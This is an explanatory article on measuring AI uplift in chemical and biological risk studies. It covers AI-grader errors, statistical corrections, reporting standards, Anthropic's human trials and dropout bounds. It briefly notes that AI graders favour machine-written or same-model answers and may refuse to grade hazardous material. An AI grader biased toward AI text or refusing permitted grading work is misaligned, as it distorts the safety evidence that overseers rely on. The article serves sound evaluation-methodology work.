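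Pencharz and colleagues asked AI models for instructions for genetically modifying a petunia, and found that an AI grader missed serious faults in the answers. Human experts checked a small sample of the answers that the AI grader had scored as good enough to work, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of that sample. The grader had often accepted a generic description of a component that the rubric required answers to name. It also sometimes gave credit for information that wasn't in the answer, and it couldn't check facts. The experts checked only answers that the grader had passed, so their check doesn't show how many good answers the grader failed.

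Those were early models, but a more recent comparison found a milder form of the same problem. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten papers from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and from a university exam. The AI graded everything twice, with revised instructions the second time, and never saw the official marks. Its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97. In both rounds, its top five students at the final selection stage were the five who had made the national team, though in a different order.

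The AI was less accurate on individual parts of questions. Its mark matched the official one on 63% of the 7,058 parts in the first round and 70% in the second. It over-marked written explanations by an average of 13% of the available marks in the first round and 4% in the second. Even in the second round, it gave some credit to a fifth of the parts that the examiners had marked zero. Such errors can average out in a total over many questions, but an uplift study may have only a few tasks.

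Changing GPT-5.5's instructions can change its scores considerably. Because the instructions changed between rounds, the results don't show how consistently it would grade the same paper under the same instructions. The researchers wrote the new instructions after studying disagreements on these same papers, so the improvement may be smaller on a new exam.

### Related models and new versions

An AI grader may also favor AI-written text. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which AI graders gave higher scores to answers from the same model, or to machine-written text in general. In an uplift study, either preference would raise the AI group's scores more than the control group's. Researchers can reduce a grader's preference for its own model's answers by using a grader from a different company than the AI under test. OpenAI used its own model to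 check the scores in its GPT-4 study, so this bias could have affected the check.

Using several AI graders helps less than it seems to, because graders that agree may be making the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

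Changing the model can change the scores as abruptly as replacing a human grader. When Farach and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o grade the same 176 documents, the models' average scores differed by only 0.34 points, but their scores for the same document differed by 1.81 points on average. A newer version isn't always more accurate. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that kappa rose from 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.78 with Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

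An AI grader's agreement with human graders also depends on the prompt. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o used a rubric and sample answers to grade students' evaluations of scientific evidence. Its kappa with human scorers was between 0.73 and 0.75, but fell to −0.05, no better than chance, when the researchers removed the context from the prompts and stopped supervising the process.

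### RAND's two studies of automated grading

RAND has tested AI graders on biology questions like those in hazardous uplift studies. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used one to score 11 models on their answers to biology questions and their instructions for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary checks suggested that the grader scored answers about as well as human experts using the same rubrics. The researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions, and they were still working on rubric problems such as how to treat the order of steps.

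The later study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of using a model as a grader. The simplest put the whole rubric and the answer in one prompt. The others split the rubric into parts, had an AI rewrite it or tuned the prompt automatically. The team tested all five methods on four kinds of material and treated expert scores as correct.

| Material | Expert reference |
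|---|---|
| 235 essays by school students | Combined scores of two or three trained graders |
| 48 answers to biology questions, written by a small AI model | Average of three biologists with doctorates |
| Records of AI agents trying to order DNA | Score from one of three biologists with doctorates |
| 596 AI responses to harmful requests | Combined judgments of three people |

The average error with the single rubric was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of weaker AI graders. This comparison was not with people, and it covered only the last two kinds of material. The weaker graders also used the single rubric, so the difference mostly shows the benefit of a better model. The evidence for a simple method comes from comparing methods within one model. When GPT-4.1 graded the responses to harmful requests, its average error was 10% of the scale with the single rubric, 24% with a rubric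 split into parts and 44% with a rewritten one. On the essays, these three methods were almost equally accurate.

Pathak and colleagues, by contrast, got better results by making their rubric more explicit. The two findings are compatible because the physicists added conditions for earning credit that the original rubric did not state, whereas an AI rewriting a rubric may add detail without adding knowledge of the subject.

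Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with two groups of three nonexperts. On the essays, its average error was 3 percentage points smaller than that of three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, it was 1.5 points smaller than that of three research assistants, but chance could explain that difference. The AI cost less than 20 cents for each set of about 48 answers, while each person cost $240 to $300.

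These results support using AI in place of untrained graders, but they don't show that it can replace a specialist. The pilots were very small, and the AI graders are now old and mostly from one company. GPT-4.1's average error on the biology answers was 12% of the scale, which would be 12 points in the invented study, more than twice the true uplift. Random errors of that size would partly average out over 40 answers. Neither study compared answers people wrote with AI to answers people wrote without it, so neither can show whether the errors would favor one group.

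### Combining human and AI scores

Before scoring any study answers, researchers should fix the model version, prompt, settings and number of repeats. A model they can download and run themselves is safest, since a provider can't update or withdraw it. Otherwise, they can have the model score the same anchor answers at the start and end of grading to see whether it has changed. They should also check that it doesn't refuse to grade hazardous material. If it refuses detailed answers more often, more scores will be missing from whichever group writes in more detail.

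The next step is to compare the AI's scores with experts' scores separately for each group. Dubois and colleagues describe statistical models that can do this. A simple version for an uplift study is:

**average score = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × grader + *d* × group × grader**

Here "group" is 1 for the AI group and 0 for the control group, and "grader" is 1 for the AI grader and 0 for the experts. In the length example, *a* is the experts' average score for the control group, which is 50. The coefficient *b* is the uplift according to the experts, which is 5 points, and *c* is how much higher the AI grader scores the control group than the experts do, which is 7 points. The differential error is *d*, which is also 5 points. Adding length to the model shows whether length accounts for *d*.

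A small validation sample can't measure *d* precisely. If the gap between AI and expert scores varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 8 points, then with ten answers from each group, the estimate of *d* has a standard error of 3.6 points. With all 40 answers, the standard error is still 2.5 points, so a differential error as large as the true uplift could fail to reach statistical significance. Researchers should publish the estimate of *d* with its confidence interval instead of reporting only that they found no significant bias.

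Researchers can then have another human regrade the answers where the human and AI scores differ greatly, without showing that person either score. If the AI favors one group, this can introduce bias even when humans set all the final scores. Suppose each group has 20 answers, and the AI flags ten AI-assisted answers and two control answers as scored too low. If the first human had by chance scored each of these 4 points too low, correcting them raises the AI group's average by 2 points and the control group's by 0.4, so the measured uplift rises by 1.6. Scores that were too high by chance stay uncorrected. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by subtracting each group's average gap between AI and human scores before looking for large disagreements.

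Some answers on which the human and the AI agree, chosen at random from both groups, also need regrading. An AI's confidence doesn't rule out mistakes. At the Olympiad's final selection stage, GPT-5.5 was confident in its marks for 1,724 question parts and didn't flag them for review, but 87 of those marks differed from the official ones by more than a point.

The published report should give the uplift calculated from the original human scores, the AI scores and the scores after regrading. If the uplift is 5 points using the original human scores and 10 using the AI scores, readers can see how much the result depends on the grader.

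### AI as the main grader or only as a check

The case for AI as the main grader is strongest in large studies. Suppose 4,000 people take part, and experts can score only 200 randomly chosen answers from each group. With the experts' scores alone, the standard error of the uplift is 1.5 points. If the AI scores all 4,000 answers and the researchers subtract the differential error found in the expert-scored sample, the standard error falls to about 0.9. In the length example, this correction would lower the AI-graded uplift from 10 to about 5. Without the expert sample, the study would wrongly report an uplift of 10 with a small standard error.

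In a study of 40 people, experts would have to score every answer just to roughly estimate the AI grader's bias, and then there is little reason to prefer the AI's scores. Human experts should be the main graders in a study this small, and the AI is more useful for finding drift and overlooked mistakes. Most uplift studies have closer to 40 participants than 4,000.

The choice is harder in medium-sized studies because experts are scarce. If the alternative is untrained graders, RAND's results support using the AI, provided that experts check a sample from both groups. For hazardous work that needs specialist judgment, the evidence isn't yet good enough to justify basing the result on an AI grader alone.

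## Judging a finished study and the error that remains

Readers of a finished uplift study can't watch the sessions or regrade the answers, so they have to judge from what the researchers disclosed whether the remaining errors are large enough to change a decision. Many small faults may not matter, but one missing detail, such as the order in which the answers were graded, can leave a precise-looking result open to doubt.

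### What the reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for the reports that developers publish on tests of chemical and biological risk. If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how closely they agreed. If an AI graded them, the report should identify the model and state whether anyone compared its scores with those of human graders or other AI graders. The report should also describe any human comparison group and how the developer recruited it. The checklist has no separate entries for blinding, grading order or drift, so developers can report these only as part of the grading process.

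The checklist is for benchmarks, in which a model works alone. An appendix gives preliminary advice on human uplift studies, but many of the main questions apply to them too. Two are especially useful for these studies: which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Without those answers, readers can't tell whether a measured uplift of 3 points should reassure them.

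*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines specifically for human trials, covering both design and reporting. The earlier advice on monitoring graders for drift and matching the two groups' interfaces comes from them. Under these guidelines, researchers should also report separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts knew who had AI. They should define the target population by its expertise and experience with AI, compare each study group with that population, and state where the findings should not be applied.

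Under other guidelines, researchers should report how many people they screened and enrolled, how many completed the study, and how many they included in the analysis. Researchers should also disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

Nobody has tested whether following these guidelines improves studies, and following all of them would be a heavy burden for a small team. *STREAM* assesses only how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. According to the guidelines, a fully transparent study with serious flaws "transparently produces the wrong answer." Both documents are more useful as lists of questions than as scoring systems, because a report that satisfies 30 guidelines and misses three may be less trustworthy than one that satisfies 20, if random assignment is among the three.

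### Human trials in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Three of Anthropic's cards from 2026 show how much readers can learn about trials with people from a system card.

In April, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol in virology. Six had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had the newer Claude Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols averaged 4.3 mistakes with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet.

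In June, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported "significant uplift." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes expert red teaming and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists, but reports no results from a group without AI.

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
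|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | PhD-level biologists without weapons or defense expertise | Chemists with PhDs | Five PhD-level biologists, with AI specialists |
| How Anthropic found them | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Assignment to groups | Method not stated | Method not stated | No group without AI |
| Tools | Internet only, or AI with search and research tools | Internet only, or AI | AI with search and research tools |
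| Graders | Rubric described, graders not | External experts | Independent experts, the same ones for every team |
| Blind grading | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grading order and drift | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The table covers the virology trial, the chemistry trial and the paired exercise. Anthropic didn't mark any of these gaps in its descriptions as details withheld for security. The researchers may have graded blind and in random order without mentioning it, but readers can't assume they did.

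The chemistry trial is too small to support much on its own. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so even if all three control participants had scored below all seven people with AI, random assignment would produce that pattern once in 120 times (p = 0.008). This would miss the guidelines' threshold of 0.005 for new claims. Anthropic may have used "significant" to mean "large," but with so few people, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

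The virology trial is more informative, though comparisons across its rounds are less reliable. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to do 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic acknowledged that such differences may have affected the results. Chance or stricter grading could also explain the gap. Regrading a few protocols from each round together would help test whether grading became stricter.

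Anthropic's benchmark for notable performance in this trial was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes in the group with AI. Because the benchmark applies to one group's result rather than to uplift, harsh grading would affect it even if both groups were graded equally harshly. The group with AI averaged 4.3 mistakes, so graders would have had to count more than 2.5 too many per protocol, on average, to hide a result that met the benchmark. That would be a large error, and figures on agreement between graders would help readers judge whether it was plausible.

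Whether such an error matters depends on the decision. Anthropic couldn't be confident that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards against help with them. Finding more uplift in this trial probably wouldn't have changed that. The decision about novel weapons was closer by June, when Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for them but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Errors in the evidence for that conclusion could matter much more.

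### Estimates from people who all had AI

When a study has no control group, developers can ask participants how they would have managed without AI. In the September exercise, seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar figures from Anthropic's November card. In two exercises with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

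These are opinions about what an experiment would have found, had anyone run it. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Experts who grade finished work may be better judges, but their estimates still depend on what they imagine people can do without AI.

In the June version of the exercise, two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with specialists. Anthropic suggested that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge." But all six teams had the model, so the result doesn't show that specialists would have won without it. In September, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Anthropic also said graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, which may mean the grading was blind, though Anthropic didn't say so in its description.

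Another weakness of red teamers' ratings is that the experts were rating plans they had helped to produce. For Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts gave the model's help a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score none of them gave. With so few ratings, it is better to publish each one, as Anthropic did in a chart.

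Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable for any one release, since the trials take a lot of expert time. But small gains could add up over several releases without anyone measuring the total. Mowshowitz thinks the latest increase was probably too small to matter, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a dangerous change in advance. He also wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. A trial at fixed intervals, with an internet-only control group and a stated level of concern, would address both problems.

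### Absent details and withheld ones

Developers have good reason to keep parts of these studies secret. A rubric that lists 18 ways to ruin a procedure could help someone avoid them. Even a report without technical detail can draw attackers' attention to a promising approach.

The argument for disclosure is that companies profit from releasing their models, and outsiders can't check a safety claim without knowing how the company reached it. *STREAM* cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the drugmaker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. These cases show why a company's own summary may not be enough, though they aren't evidence that AI developers are misleading anyone.

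Developers can avoid much of this conflict by separating the content of a task from the method of the study. They can withhold the questions, answers, rubric items and the steps at which participants failed, and still nearly always publish the size of each group, how they assigned people, how many dropped out, who was blinded and the order of grading. In the invented study, a table of 40 rows could give each answer's group, grader, position in the queue and score. Readers could use it to recalculate the uplift and look for drift without learning anything about the task.

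It is harder to decide whether some details are safe to publish. Naming the laboratory that supplied the participants could expose people who have handled sensitive material, but describing them as "staff from three university biology departments" would usually be safe. A high success rate might encourage attackers, but it may also be the main evidence for stronger safeguards.

*STREAM* recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. This is a sensible compromise if the statement specifies what the body checked, such as "we confirmed from the grading records that the order was random", because readers learn very little from "we reviewed the study". The reviewers still depend on the records they receive, and they may have little time before a release.

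Developers should also mark where they have removed information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, and a system card could include a similar list for each human trial. Readers would then know whether a missing detail was withheld or simply left out.

### Adding up the errors that remain

Suppose the invented study reports an uplift of 3 points, and a developer has decided in advance that 5 points would justify stronger safeguards. The result appears to be safely below that level. But a careful reader finds three problems that could have hidden part of the uplift, using the sizes calculated earlier for this study:

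| Remaining problem | Uplift it could hide |
|---|---|
| Grader became harsher while alternating between the groups | 0.2 |
| More control participants owned useful software | 1.5 |
| Two control participants secretly used AI | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **2.2** |

The true uplift could therefore be as high as 3 + 2.2 = 5.2 points. The study can't rule out a concerning level of uplift, even before accounting for sampling error.

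Contamination really removes a share of the uplift, but the exact calculation, (3 + 0.2 + 1.5) ÷ 0.9, also gives 5.2.

Simply adding the errors is appropriate here because all three problems would hide uplift. When independent errors are equally likely to raise or lower the result, statisticians often take the square root of the sum of their squares, because adding their full sizes is usually too pessimistic. For these figures, that method would give about 1.6 points and an upper figure of 4.6, below the level of concern. But it would be too optimistic here, because contamination with a helpful AI doesn't raise the measured uplift.

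If nobody recorded who owned the software, the direction of the tool imbalance is unknown. The AI group could just as easily have had more of the software, and the measured uplift would then be 1.5 points too high. If it is also unknown which group was graded first, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.2 points.

An inventory of participants' tools would narrow this range. If it showed that the groups were equally likely to own the software, the upper figure would fall to 3.7. If it confirmed the imbalance, the researchers could correct for it by raising their estimate from 3 points to 4.5. The upper figure would still be 5.2, but readers would know that the true uplift was probably close to the level of concern.

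A larger sample can't make up for this missing information. The table shows the upper end of the 95% confidence interval when the measured uplift is 3.

| Participants | Upper limit with no systematic error | Upper limit if 2.2 points could be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| 4,000 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

With 4,000 participants and no systematic error, the study could rule out an uplift of 5 points. But if systematic error could be hiding 2.2 points of uplift, no number of participants would be enough, because the upper limit on uplift can't fall below 5.2. If an inventory showed that both groups had the same tools, the upper limit with 4,000 participants would be 4.6, low enough to support the developer's conclusion.

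Researchers should set these allowances before they see the uplift, using evidence such as anchor scores, tool inventories and exit surveys. Anyone who sets them afterward can make almost any result look safe or dangerous.

### How large an error would change the decision

Published reports often don't contain enough information to estimate each error, but readers can still work out how large an error would have to be to change the decision. In this example, an error would have to lower the measured uplift by 2 points for the true uplift to be 5.

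| Possible error | How much of it would hide 2 points |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Eight of the 20 control participants use AI and get its full benefit |
| Software worth 6 points | About seven more owners in the control group than in the AI group |
| Drift, with all control answers graded first | Grader becomes 0.1 points harsher with each answer |
| Drift, with strict alternation starting with a control answer | Grader becomes 2 points harsher with each answer |

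Eight people secretly using AI would be a lot in a supervised one-day study, but not in one where participants go home every evening. The last two rows show why the grading order is worth disclosing. A grader who finished the control group first could hide 2 points of uplift by becoming only about 4 points harsher over the whole queue. If she alternated between the groups, she would have to become 78 points harsher, which anyone would notice.

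This method tests one error at a time, so it can be too reassuring. In the worked example, none of the three problems alone would have hidden 2 points, but together they could hide 2.2 points.

### Unequal dropout and Lee bounds

Dropout needs a separate calculation because the missing scores could be high or low. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the threat that control participants who find the tasks hardest may leave. Losing them shrinks the apparent effect of AI, although the guidelines say it would inflate the effect.

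Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how far unequal dropout could have moved a result. For example, a small study might assign ten people to each group. Everyone in the AI group finishes, with scores of 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 80, an average of 55. Only eight control participants finish, and they average 52, so the measured uplift is 3 points.

The AI group may include two people who would have left if they had been assigned to work without AI. Nobody knows who they are, so the method removes two people from the AI group in the two most extreme ways:

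- If they were the two lowest scorers, the other eight average 60, and the uplift is 60 − 52 = 8 points.
- If they were the two highest scorers, the other eight average 50, and the uplift is 50 − 52 = −2 points.

The Lee bounds are −2 and 8, so dropout alone could hide an uplift above 5. The bounds apply only to people who would have finished whichever group they were in, and they don't include sampling error.

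The method assumes that assignment affects dropout in only one direction. Here, being in the AI group may lead some people to stay, but it must not make anyone leave who would have stayed in the control group. A chatbot that frustrated some participants into leaving and encouraged others to stay would violate this assumption. If both groups lose the same share of people, the method removes nobody and gives a single figure, which would be misleading if weak participants had left one group and strong participants the other.

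Researchers who don't trust the assumption can fill in the two missing control scores with 0 or 100. The uplift for all 20 people then ranges from −6.6 to 13.4 points. A range that wide is of little use for a decision, which is a good reason to spend money on keeping people in the study.

### Whom the result describes

Volunteer bias affects whether the result applies to other people, not how accurately the study measures its own participants, so it doesn't belong in the 2.2-point total. There is also no sensible number to add for people who never volunteered, and a guess of 1 point would make the total look more complete than the evidence allows.

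Readers should compare a study's participants with the people named in the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but the participants in its virology trial had PhD-level training. Anthropic accurately presents the trial as a test of help for experts. The result is much weaker evidence about people with less training, who might gain more from basic explanations or fail to notice the model's mistakes.

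When a study's participants don't match the population of interest, the conclusion should name the people studied, for example, "AI added between 3 and 5.2 points for these experts, before accounting for sampling error." A developer can then decide whether to run another study or add a safety margin for other users. That margin is a policy choice, so the report should present it separately from the measurements.

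### Checking a finding of no uplift

Critics usually look for mistakes that might have produced a surprising effect. They may check a finding of no uplift less carefully, even though contamination, shared advice and random mistakes in pass-or-fail grading can all make a real uplift look smaller than it is.

A result that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't show that the AI is safe. For small or absent effects, the guidelines suggest equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Here, the upper confidence limit, including any allowance for hidden uplift, has to be below 5 points. With 40 participants and no systematic error, the measured uplift would have to be below −4.3 points. Even if the AI made no difference, a study of this size would get such a result less than one time in five.

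Researchers can also test whether their study is able to detect uplift by including a harmless task on which AI is known to help a great deal. If the AI group does no better on that task either, participants may not be using the AI properly, or the control group may be using it too. The known gain has to be large because, with 40 participants, a true gain of 10 points would be statistically significant only slightly more than half the time, while a gain of 20 points almost always would be.

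Passing this test doesn't show that the main result is sound, because some problems affect only the hazardous task. The model may refuse to answer questions about that task, or the task may be so hard that nobody succeeds with or without AI. Readers should check the refusal counts and the control group's scores before accepting that the AI didn't help.
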